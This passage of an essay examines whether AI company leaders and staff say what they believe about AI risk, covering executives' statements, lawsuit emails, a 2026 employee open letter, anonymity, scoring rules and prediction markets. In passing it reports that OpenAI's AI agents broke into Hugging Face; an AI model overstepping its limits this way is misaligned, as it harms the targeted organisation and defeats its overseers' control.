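Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has changed his message least. He signed the 2023 statement and that autumn urged governments to take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. In 2025 he compared the technology to nuclear energy and called deception by AI "incredibly dangerous", according to the Future of Life Institute. He was also among the five industry leaders who signed the June 2026 letter on AI-made pathogens. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google as a whole and answers more directly to its shareholders, told the Paris AI summit in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Both men work for Google and have access to much the same evidence, so the difference may come from their jobs, or from who they are, since Hassabis had worried about AI long before Google bought his company.

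Zuckerberg, by contrast, was dismissive at first. In 2016 an interviewer asked him whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". On a podcast in 2024 he described deception by AI as a longer-term, theoretical risk, and said he lay awake worrying more about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI. Meta was then releasing its models for anyone to download, and this worry was also an argument for doing so. In July 2025, while spending heavily on a new superintelligence team, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. His beliefs may have changed as AI improved, but Meta's commercial interest in openness was also changing.

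Zuckerberg seems to have said much the same in private. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 dinner at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Elon Musk to stop talking about the dangers of AI, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. The account is second-hand, but it suggests that Zuckerberg found such talk politically dangerous as well as wrong.

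### Private messages from Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. His lawyers put many of the founders' emails into court filings, and OpenAI published others in its defence.

The emails suggest that the founders' fear of powerful AI was real. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, told Musk that they were afraid of an "AGI dictatorship" and didn't want a company structure that would let him become the dictator. They didn't expect the public to read their email, so they had little reason to perform for an audience. But they were negotiating with Musk, and an appeal to safety was a good argument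 for limiting his control.

Other documents show the founders being less than frank, though not about risk. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." People who joined OpenAI because they admired its openness would have wanted to know that. In a private journal from 2017, Brockman worried that if the founders said they were committed to the non-profit and turned it into a business three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had taken the journal passages out of context.

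Sutskever testified about a memo he wrote to OpenAI's board in 2023, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" to his executives. He wrote it to persuade the board to remove Altman, and it was about how Altman ran the company. It might make a listener more cautious about everything Altman says, but it doesn't show whether he understates or exaggerates the danger of AI.

None of the widely reported messages shows a founder privately dismissing a danger he warned about in public. Musk's lawyers would have had good reason to publish one, because it would have made OpenAI's leaders look like frauds. But the case was about money, control and charitable status, so lawyers on both sides chose documents about those subjects. Most of the emails also date from 2015 to 2018, before OpenAI had a product to sell. They are reasonable evidence that the founders' early fears were sincere,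 but almost no evidence of what Altman believed when he testified in 2025.

### The case that warnings are marketing

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Altman has used danger in a similar way. Shortly after his company's agents attacked Hugging Face, he said that the singularity had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted an expert who said the breach did not prove this.

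A founder's warning about the dangers of AI can attract investment. For example, an investor might value an AI start-up at $100 billion because she gives it a 1% chance of becoming worth $10 trillion. The founder's warning then convinces her that AI is more powerful than she had thought. She raises the chance of success to 2%, provided AI doesn't destroy everything first, which she thinks is 10% likely. She now values the company at $180 billion. The danger gives her little reason to avoid investing in this company, because if AI kills everyone, she will die whichever company she backed.

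Warnings may also lead to rules that favour large companies. A licence that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Companies can benefit from warnings even if their leaders are sincere. Investors and recruits may prefer founders who really believe they are building something powerful and dangerous, which would help those founders raise money and hire.

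The share price slightly supports this. Parekh, citing Reuters, writes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced his delays. The announcement evidently didn't frighten investors off, but shares move for many reasons, and investors may only have been relieved that the delays were so short.

### Objections to the marketing thesis

Warnings have brought the companies plenty of trouble, including Moreno's letter and an antitrust suit. Altman seems to think that the public has heard too little about AI's benefits. In August 2026 he said that the industry had "not done a very good job" of explaining them, according to the Washington Examiner. These problems came late, though, and a start-up trying to raise its first billion dollars in 2021 didn't have to worry about how senators would react.

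Several executives warned about AI before they had anything to sell. Musk called it humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was calling it his greatest worry for the century by 2011. Altman's posts warning about AI are a weaker example, because he proposed an AI project to Musk within a few months of publishing them. He had no product when he wrote them, but he may already have been planning the project.

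If fear sold AI, the companies that sell most of it should be spreading fear too. But Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Defenders of the thesis can reply that these companies already had customers and didn't need to make grand promises about the future, but the thesis then applies only to young companies that need capital.

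The claim that executives want rules to shut out competitors fits Altman's record poorly. In 2023 OpenAI proposed strict oversight for the most powerful systems, but its *Governance of superintelligence* advised against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", which would have spared most small rivals. OpenAI then opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024, and Altman rejected prior approval in 2025. A company that wanted licensing as a barrier would have pressed for it when it had the chance. Perhaps OpenAI wants credit for supporting regulation in general while fighting each actual rule, but then its warnings serve to protect its image, not to keep out competitors. The claim fits Amodei better, because he still asks for binding rules, but a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would slow the leading companies most.

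### Progress oversold and undersold

Two episodes from 2025 show companies overstating what their models could do. In one, in October, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about, which is useful, but it hadn't solved the problems itself. Hassabis replied, "this is embarrassing", and Weil deleted his post.

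In April that year Meta had advertised a second-place ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Meta had submitted a special version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked around 32nd. Meta denied training its models on test questions, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different tests.

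Outsiders caught both errors within days because anyone could look up the proofs or test the released model. The errors might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and claims about unreleased models are much harder to check. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that he strongly expected progress to continue into recursive self-improvement "based on internal results", in a passage skybrian quotes in *An alien mind*. Outsiders can't see those results, so they have to decide how far to trust him.

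Companies have also been too cautious in their forecasts. In November 2025 OpenAI forecast that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones by 2028, according to Particle.news. By November 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, writes that the proof threw the mathematical world into disarray. Weil's boast was false when he made it, but it was a much bigger mistake to conclude from that that AI was nowhere near serious mathematics.

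Amodei's best-known forecast was closer to right. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. His forecast was a few months early for Anthropic, and he had seemed to mean code at all companies.

Insiders sometimes know about progress long before the public does. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. They wondered how to alert people. OpenAI didn't release a model built on this kind of reasoning until September 2024, so for more than a year, outsiders who thought the company was exaggerating lacked the most important evidence. However, Pachocki wrote this three years later, and people tend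 to remember their correct hunches better than their wrong ones.

Altman's emphasis has shifted back and forth, though his beliefs may have changed much less. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started". His statement of principles in April 2026 mentioned AGI only in passing, as TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* points out, and by July he was saying that the singularity was here. But in August, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, he admitted to TIME that the company had fallen behind on pretraining, according to ThePrint. A chief executive who cared only about hype would have kept that to himself, unless he thought investors already knew.

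### Which predicted bias fits each executive?

The table matches each record with the models of reputation and social pressure. The matches are judgments, because several models predict similar behaviour.

| Speaker and audience | Bias that fits best | What a sincere view could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, to politicians | Saying what powerful listeners want to hear (Kuran) | His greater alarm after July 2026, but not the contrasts of summer 2025 |
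| Altman, to customers and investors | Exaggerating capability to stand out (Effinger and Polborn; contests) | Much of it, since progress often beat the forecasts |
| Amodei, to the public | Taking a middle position because listeners suspect both hype and alarmism (Morris) | His call for a slowdown in September 2026 |
| Amodei, after the share sale | Stressing the more reassuring half of a mixed belief | All of it, if he always thought the risk depended on choices |
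| Hassabis, to the press and governments | None is clear | All of it |
| Zuckerberg, to the public | Slanting the message to suit Meta's strategy | His early dismissals, and perhaps his later caution |

Morris's model predicts that speakers will present themselves as moderate when their audience suspects them of bias in both directions. Altman's reference to "pragmatic centrists" and Amodei's dislike of "doomerism" fit that prediction. The model doesn't specify which views count as moderate, and that changed a lot in 2026. Calling for the leading companies to slow down would have sounded extreme in May 2025, but by September 2026 both men could describe that position as moderate.

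A change of mind explains that shift better than marketing does. Altman and Amodei are bitter rivals, yet both became more alarmed in the same few months, after an incident that outside investigators had examined. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, which gave them a shared motive, but Anthropic had filed to do so before the incident, and OpenAI's part in it was embarrassing. A change of mind is a weaker explanation for differences in what they told different audiences around the same time, when the evidence was the same.

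## Does anonymity bring out honest views?

Employees can speak anonymously about AI more easily than a chief executive can. If they temper what they say because managers, colleagues and future employers are judging them, anonymity should make them franker. Some of the best evidence comes from the committee that sets American interest rates. For years its members believed that nobody outside the room would learn who had said what, until one autumn they found out that this information would become public.

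### Judging the advice or judging the result

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) asked when an employer is better off knowing less about an expert. Seeing what the expert did can harm the employer when the expert has certain kinds of evidence, whereas seeing how the decision turned out does not. If the employer can see the advice, the expert has a reason to ignore private evidence and say whatever people expect an able expert to say. This leads to worse decisions and makes it harder for the employer to tell good experts from bad ones.

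The figures used for Ann and Bob can illustrate this. A company asks a researcher whether a new model is safe, and everyone starts out 60% sure that it is. Half of all researchers are able and right 80% of the time, and the rest are guessing. This researcher's evidence points to danger, which raises the probability of danger from 40% to 55%. If the boss will eventually learn the truth and judge the researcher by it, the researcher does best to give the warning. But if the boss will only ever see the advice, saying "safe" raises the researcher's reputation from 0.50 to 0.53 and saying "dangerous" lowers it to 0.47, because an able researcher examining a model that is probably safe will probably find it safe.

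In this example, the boss can see the advice without doing any harm as long as the outcome is visible too. Prat also found that the two kinds of transparency complement each other. Audiences usually hear statements about AI catastrophe at once but may never see the outcome, which is the harmful combination. Anonymity is one way to stop the audience from judging the speaker by the statement alone.

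### What the interest-rate committee did after 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. Its staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members thought the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, after pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had typed up the tapes before erasing them and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish all the transcripts, past and future, with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) recounts that Greenspan had told Congress he feared publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

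Members first thought they were speaking in private and later knew the public would read their words, so economists could compare what they said in each period. Nobody has a comparable pair of records for an AI company.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, made the comparison for 1989 to 1997. Greenspan would propose an interest rate, the others would respond, and then the voting members would vote. He was in Ann's position and they were in Bob's. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with his proposal, even allowing for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. Their voting didn't change, which makes sense because the votes had always been public. Before 1993, a member might argue against a proposal and then vote for it, but this became less common afterwards. In those earlier years, the votes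 alone would have made the committee look more united than it was.

The economy was changing too, which might have given members less to disagree about. Hansen and colleagues doubt that a before-and-after comparison can fully allow for this, so they compared new members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more reason to build a reputation. They used software to sort speech by topic and analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members discuss the economy and can prepare what to say. After 1993, newcomers used more figures and covered more topics in this part, relative to experienced members. In the second part, where members discuss what to do about interest rates and have to improvise more, newcomers interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

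Publicity made new members both better prepared and more conformist. Their remarks also began to have more influence on what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, went on to discuss. Hansen and colleagues conclude from this greater influence that the gain from preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity.

In *How transparency kills information aggregation*, Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes also found conformity in a laboratory experiment. Participants shared less of what they knew when outsiders could watch, but more than the theory predicted. Some people evidently like to be honest or helpful even when it doesn't benefit them.

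For AI companies, these studies suggest that anonymity would bring out more disagreement but also more careless answers. A researcher who estimates the risk of extinction in an anonymous survey has little reason to work it out carefully. The studies also suggest that publishing a company's internal debates could change them. Elon Musk's lawsuit made private emails from OpenAI's founders public, so anyone who runs an AI company now has a reason to write emails that could be read in court and to argue candidly only by phone.

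### Surveys that hide each person's answer

An ordinary anonymous survey still requires people to trust whoever collects the answers. Two methods protect respondents even from the people running the survey.

In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees, for example, four harmless statements such as "I cycle to work", and each person reports only how many are true of them. The other group sees the same four and a sensitive one, such as "I have given a lower estimate of AI risk in public than I believe". If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second group's is 2.3, the sensitive statement is true of about 20% of people, though nobody has said which statements apply to them. Anyone who answers "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them, so a good list includes a harmless statement that is true of almost no one.

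Randomised response, a survey method the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, uses chance to conceal each person's true answer. In a common version, each respondent tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% of people say yes, the coin accounts for 50 percentage points. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%.

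The coin doesn't fully protect respondents. In this example, yes is the true answer for a third of the people who say it, compared with a fifth of all respondents, so a manager who saw someone's yes would have slightly more reason to suspect them. The method also depends on people obeying the coin. If one in ten of those who get heads refuses to say yes because it feels like a confession, the share of yes answers drops to 55% and the estimate falls by half, to 10%.

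Both methods also make the estimate much less precise. The table assumes that the true rate is 20% and that totals from the list's harmless statements have a standard deviation of one.

| Method | Margin of error with 1,000 respondents | Respondents needed to match a direct question put to 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2.5 points either way | 1,000 |
| Randomised response | 6 points either way | 6,000 |
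| List experiment | 13 points either way | About 27,000 |

Frontier companies may have too few staff for the list experiment to work well. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, July 2026) reproduced a count of LinkedIn profiles that put the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at 26,259. Randomised response is more practical, since a survey of 1,000 people could at least show whether the share who understate the risk is nearer 20% or 50%.

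Either method could also detect gaps between private belief and public statement, without identifying anyone, by asking respondents whether they have said less in public than they believe. People in sincere denial would still answer no. No published survey of frontier companies' staff appears to have used either method.

### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier", and who hid their name

In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies could choose whether to put their names to "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement of concern. It appeared on 28 July, the week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The three-paragraph statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, it asks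 the American government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the language "notably careful and slightly vague".

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Besides Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the signers included four more of Anthropic's co-founders, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta's chief scientist. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports that signers had to verify a company email address or send proof of employment,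 such as a photograph of their badge. The organisers checked anonymous signers in the same way and then left their names off the list.

The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day gives an employer for each of the 1,134 signers, including the 267 (24%) who were anonymous.

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Share anonymous | Company's response that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | Endorsed the statement |
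| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | Endorsed the statement |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | No immediate comment |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | Declined to comment; its head argued against such fears |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | Varied |

Meta's signers were no more likely to be anonymous than OpenAI's, which suggests that people did not hide their names mainly out of fear of their employers. If they had, Meta should have had the highest share of anonymous signers, because on the day the statement came out, Mark Zuckerberg published an article in *The Wall Street Journal* criticising AI developers for dwelling on doom. He also thought it dangerous to believe that AI is safe only if power over it is extremely concentrated. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed by name and added that AI was advancing at a rate "our society might not be ready for".

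The comparison is weaker than it looks because only 62 people at Meta signed, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 29%. Employees who are afraid of their boss can also choose not to sign, which is safer than trusting strangers with a photograph of their badge, so Meta's most frightened employees may be missing from the list.

Almost a quarter of Anthropic's signers hid their names, although their chief executive had signed by name. Fear of the company can hardly explain most of that, so other motives must be common. Across Anthropic and OpenAI, 22% of signers were anonymous. At that rate, Google would have had about 41 anonymous signers, but it had 67. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Google's silence may have made its staff more nervous, or they may have remembered how the company treated Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Google is also much older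 and larger, and its staff may have different habits.

The companies' responses don't closely match the signers' decisions either. Many employees probably signed before they knew that OpenAI and Anthropic would endorse the statement, since the endorsements came after its release.

### How a joint statement makes dissent cheaper

In the earlier example of Kuran's theory, ten researchers all thought their lab was reckless, but only one spoke because the second would speak only after two others had. An organiser can solve this problem by collecting all ten signatures privately and publishing them together. Each researcher then goes public alongside nine others, which is enough for even the most timid. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" seems to have worked roughly this way. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the letter was circulating before its release,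 and it had more than a thousand names on its first day.

Signing as part of a large group also lowers each person's risk. If a company is prepared to punish five people, a lone critic is sure to be one of them, but each of OpenAI's 330 signers would have a 1.5% chance. The company would also find it harder to claim that the five had done something unusual.

The other benefit is common knowledge: everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Ten worried colleagues may each believe that they are the only one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, America and the labs all see that the others want to slow down too. The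 Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction published in May 2023, had the same purpose. It explains that it can be hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that the sentence is meant to show how many experts share them.

A statement with anonymous signatures is convincing only if readers believe the signers are real, so the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" checked badges. Verified anonymous signatures count towards the total, but they do less to reassure a hesitant colleague, who can't tell whether anyone on the same team has signed.

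### What a signature reveals

An employee who signs a statement that the company supports isn't necessarily dissenting. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, 300 are seriously worried about AI. If the company endorses a statement, half of the worried employees sign it, and so do a fifth of the others, because it seems reasonable and their bosses have signed. Only 52% of the 290 signers are worried. If the company is hostile to the statement, perhaps 30 worried employees and 7 others sign, so 81% of the signers are worried. By this reasoning, one signature from Meta is better evidence of private concern than one from Anthropic, where not signing may even have taken more courage than signing.

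The signers held different views. Jacob Coxon signed by name six weeks before he resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, wrote when he signed that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. The Decoder quotes another signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, as saying that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but that a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. A reader who saw only their four names couldn't tell these views apart, because a signature conveys little detail, like the two messages that Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert can credibly send.

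To attract so many people, the organisers needed wording that even the least worried could accept. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, criticised the statement for "softpedaling". He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, while many signers would be thinking of AI that replaces humanity. thezvi, who quotes Soares, agrees that the phrase is ambiguous on purpose but defends the choice, because fewer people would have signed a blunter statement. A joint statement therefore tends to understate what most of its signers believe, even when each would happily say more.

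News outlets can overstate AI employees' concerns. The headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) goes well beyond the article's text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Official endorsements are also hard to interpret. Huxiu notes that four days earlier OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and dozens of other companies had signed a letter defending openly released models and opposing early restrictions on them. The two positions are compatible, but signing both reveals little about which matters more to a company. Some readers suspected a commercial motive. One commenter on Hacker News asked whether the American labs wanted to change the rules because Chinese open models were catching up.

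The comments that 70 signers added are better evidence of what people think, because each signer chose the words. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "an insane and suicidal thing to do" without international governance. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics," and said those dynamics make catastrophe much more likely. Both gave their names. For people like them, signing alongside many others seems to have mattered more than anonymity, or perhaps they would have said the same thing alone.

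### The 2024 letter was a riskier one to sign

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from June 2024, had only thirteen signers. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. The letter criticised the companies directly, and none of them had endorsed it. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Two years later, 330 people from OpenAI signed "Pacing the Frontier", 272 of them by name.

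The 2024 letter accused the companies of hiding information and silencing critics, whereas the 2026 statement blamed competition and asked the government for help. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had become five or ten times more tolerant of dissent. OpenAI had released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses only a few weeks before the first letter came out, so current employees had little reason yet to trust the change. Because signing the first letter was more dangerous, each of its signatures is stronger evidence of a sincere grievance, but thirteen signatures can't show how common the grievance was.

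The signers of the 2024 letter also asked companies to set up an anonymous process for staff to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Unlike most readers of an anonymous public statement, these recipients could investigate the concerns. OpenAI said it had a hotline for anonymous concerns, but staff who use a company-run hotline have to trust the company.

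The letter's vagueness made it easy to dismiss. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect "jaw-dropping allegations". The journalist found only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, and expected people to read their existing beliefs about AI safety into the letter. The journalist preferred a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published under his own name the same day.

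### Why anonymous warnings persuade so few people

More detail makes an anonymous warning more convincing but also makes its author easier to identify. If a researcher writes anonymously that an unreleased model failed a particular test, and only four people saw the result, the company has only four people to suspect, one of whom may already be known for worrying. Even an employer's name can narrow the search at a small company. Mistral, Imbue and humans& each had a single anonymous signer on the July 2026 list, and a manager at a firm with thirty staff could probably make a good guess at who signed. An employer may also be able to see a message sent to a work address to confirm a signer's identity.

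Anonymity therefore protects people much better when they give a general opinion, such as that progress is too fast, than when they offer the hard evidence that outsiders need.

Anonymity lets people speak without having to answer for what they say, which protects exaggeration as well as honesty. A researcher who invents an alarming test result under their own name risks their career if colleagues contradict it, but may lose nothing by inventing it anonymously. An anonymous source could also be a rival's employee or someone who has never worked in AI. Verification like that used for "Pacing the Frontier" rules out impostors but doesn't show whether an employee is telling the truth.

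Readers who understand this will give an anonymous report less weight. In the earlier example, a test alarm justified raising the estimated probability that a model was dangerous from 10% to 31%. If a reader thinks that half of the people who might post anonymously would report an alarm whatever the test showed, an anonymous report of an alarm justifies raising the estimate to only about 14%. Honest reports are then largely ignored because readers can't tell them from the others.

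Anonymity also stops people from building a reputation on correct forecasts, so an ambitious researcher with good evidence has less reason to share it. The older economic forecasters in Lamont's study may have been bold only because a magazine printed their names. Withholding names could restrain speakers who are tempted to show off, but it could also discourage those who need some credit for the trouble of working out an unpopular answer.

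A lasting pseudonym can preserve some of the reward. One of OpenAI's signers appears on the list only as "Roon", the name of a well-known account on X. thezvi quotes Roon as saying that he had signed with his real name but that the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler. Readers who don't know who Roon is can still look up what the account said before and whether it proved correct. But OpenAI presumably knows who he is, so the pseudonym protects him only from strangers.

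## Do scored forecasts and betting markets bring out honest views?

Anonymity makes it safer to state an opinion, but it doesn't give people a reason to think carefully about it. Scored forecasts and betting markets do, because they reward people for being right. Whether they also reward honesty depends on what else the forecaster could gain or lose and whether anyone will ever learn the answer.

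### What the Brier score charges for understatement

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, is a common way to grade probability forecasts. A forecaster states a probability *p*, and the score is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) classes the Brier score as strictly proper, meaning that forecasters expect a better score from reporting their true belief than from any other answer. Lower scores are better. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 20% chance that an AI system will cause a serious accident next year. If she says 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. If she says 5%, it is 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05², or 0.1825. In general, someone who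 believes *q* and says *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². She can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only when she says what she believes.

Saying 5% therefore loses her an expected 0.0225 points, and she will say it if she values the gain to her reputation more than those points. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that scoring rules implicitly assume an expert who maximises expected utility. The usual calculation leaves out reputation because it counts only the utility from the score.

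The next table shows what she would lose if a sponsor charged her $10,000 for each point.

| She believes 20% and says | Expected score | Expected cost of not saying 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1600 | $0 |
| 18% | 0.1604 | $4 |
| 15% | 0.1625 | $25 |
| 10% | 0.1700 | $100 |
| 5% | 0.1825 | $225 |
| 0% | 0.2000 | $400 |

Small understatements cost her almost nothing. If each percentage point she takes off her figure earns her $10 of goodwill at work, her best answer is 15%. Doubling the stakes raises it to 17.5%, but no finite stake makes 20% the best answer. The employee in the earlier vesting example expected to lose $25,000 by taking a 1% risk of dismissal. If saying 20% carried that risk and saying 5% didn't, the sponsor would have to charge more than $1.1 million per point of the score to make 20% the better answer. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) notes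 that a strictly proper score stays strictly proper when multiplied by a positive number, so the sponsor can raise the stakes without spoiling the rule, but few sponsors could afford to raise them this far.

The Brier score gives an even weaker incentive for honesty about rare disasters. At $10,000 a point, someone who believes the chance is 1% but reports 0.1% loses less than a dollar on average. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, suits such questions better because its penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who calls something impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

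Hiding the forecast from the employer would be much cheaper. An outside scorekeeper could collect answers in confidence and publish only each person's average score over many questions. Forecasters would get credit for accuracy without their managers learning what they had said about any particular risk. The scorekeeper would have to avoid giving a prize for the best score, since contests reward exaggerated forecasts.

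### Markets inside companies

A prediction market uses prices instead of scores. People trade a share that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents implies a 5% chance. Someone who believes the chance is 20% expects to make 15 cents on each share, and gives up that expected profit by not buying.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied betting markets that Google, Ford and a third company ran for their own staff on matters like sales and launch dates. An earlier draft names the third company as Koch Industries. The markets had few traders and weak incentives, but the paper found that they still improved on the forecasts of the companies' experts, cutting the average squared error by up to 25%.

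The main flaw in Google's prediction markets was optimism. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that newly hired employees tended to take the optimistic side of trades, and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. A day's rise in the share price is very weak evidence that a project will finish on time, so mood probably explains the link better than strategy. The new hires may have been trying to please their employer, or they may have joined because they thought highly of it. People who sat within a few feet of one another also traded alike, so there were fewer independent opinions than traders. More experienced traders bet against the optimistic bias, which shrank over time.

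An AI company that ran a market on whether its next model would pass a safety test should therefore expect the price to be somewhat too optimistic at first, even if nobody was hiding anything. The company might also find the price unwelcome. For example, a manager who has promised a June launch has little use for a market that gives it a 30% chance. Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports that the economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing advocate of prediction markets, disputed the claim that the corporate markets had worked, pointing out that the companies had discontinued them.

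### Answering before seeing the consensus

Estimize is a website where analysts, students and other volunteers forecast companies' earnings. Users earn points for forecasts that beat the Wall Street consensus. The site's logs recorded which users looked at other people's forecasts before making their own. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Zhi Da and Xing Huang, used these logs to study 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015. Users who looked at others' forecasts gave less weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the average of everyone's forecasts was less accurate.

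Suppose ten people make independent estimates, each with a typical error of 10 points. Their average has a typical error of 3.2 points because the individual errors partly cancel. If nine of them see the first person's estimate and move halfway towards it, the typical error of each of those nine estimates falls to 7.1 points. But the nine now share part of the first person's mistake, so the typical error of the average rises to 5.7 points.

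People who choose to look at others' forecasts may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang persuaded Estimize to run an experiment. The site hid other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users, took their answers, then showed them the forecasts and let them revise. The average of the blind answers was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten of the 13 companies in the pilot, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. According to a summary by the Mendoza School of Business, where Da works, the blind consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, compared with 57% when users could see other estimates. From November 2015, Estimize hid everyone's forecasts, and its consensus became more accurate over the following year.

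Users also followed influential forecasters, who were no more accurate than anyone else. These results support Khanna and Slezak's remedy for cascades inside firms, which is to collect people's views before they hear each other's.

### How forecasts about AI have fared

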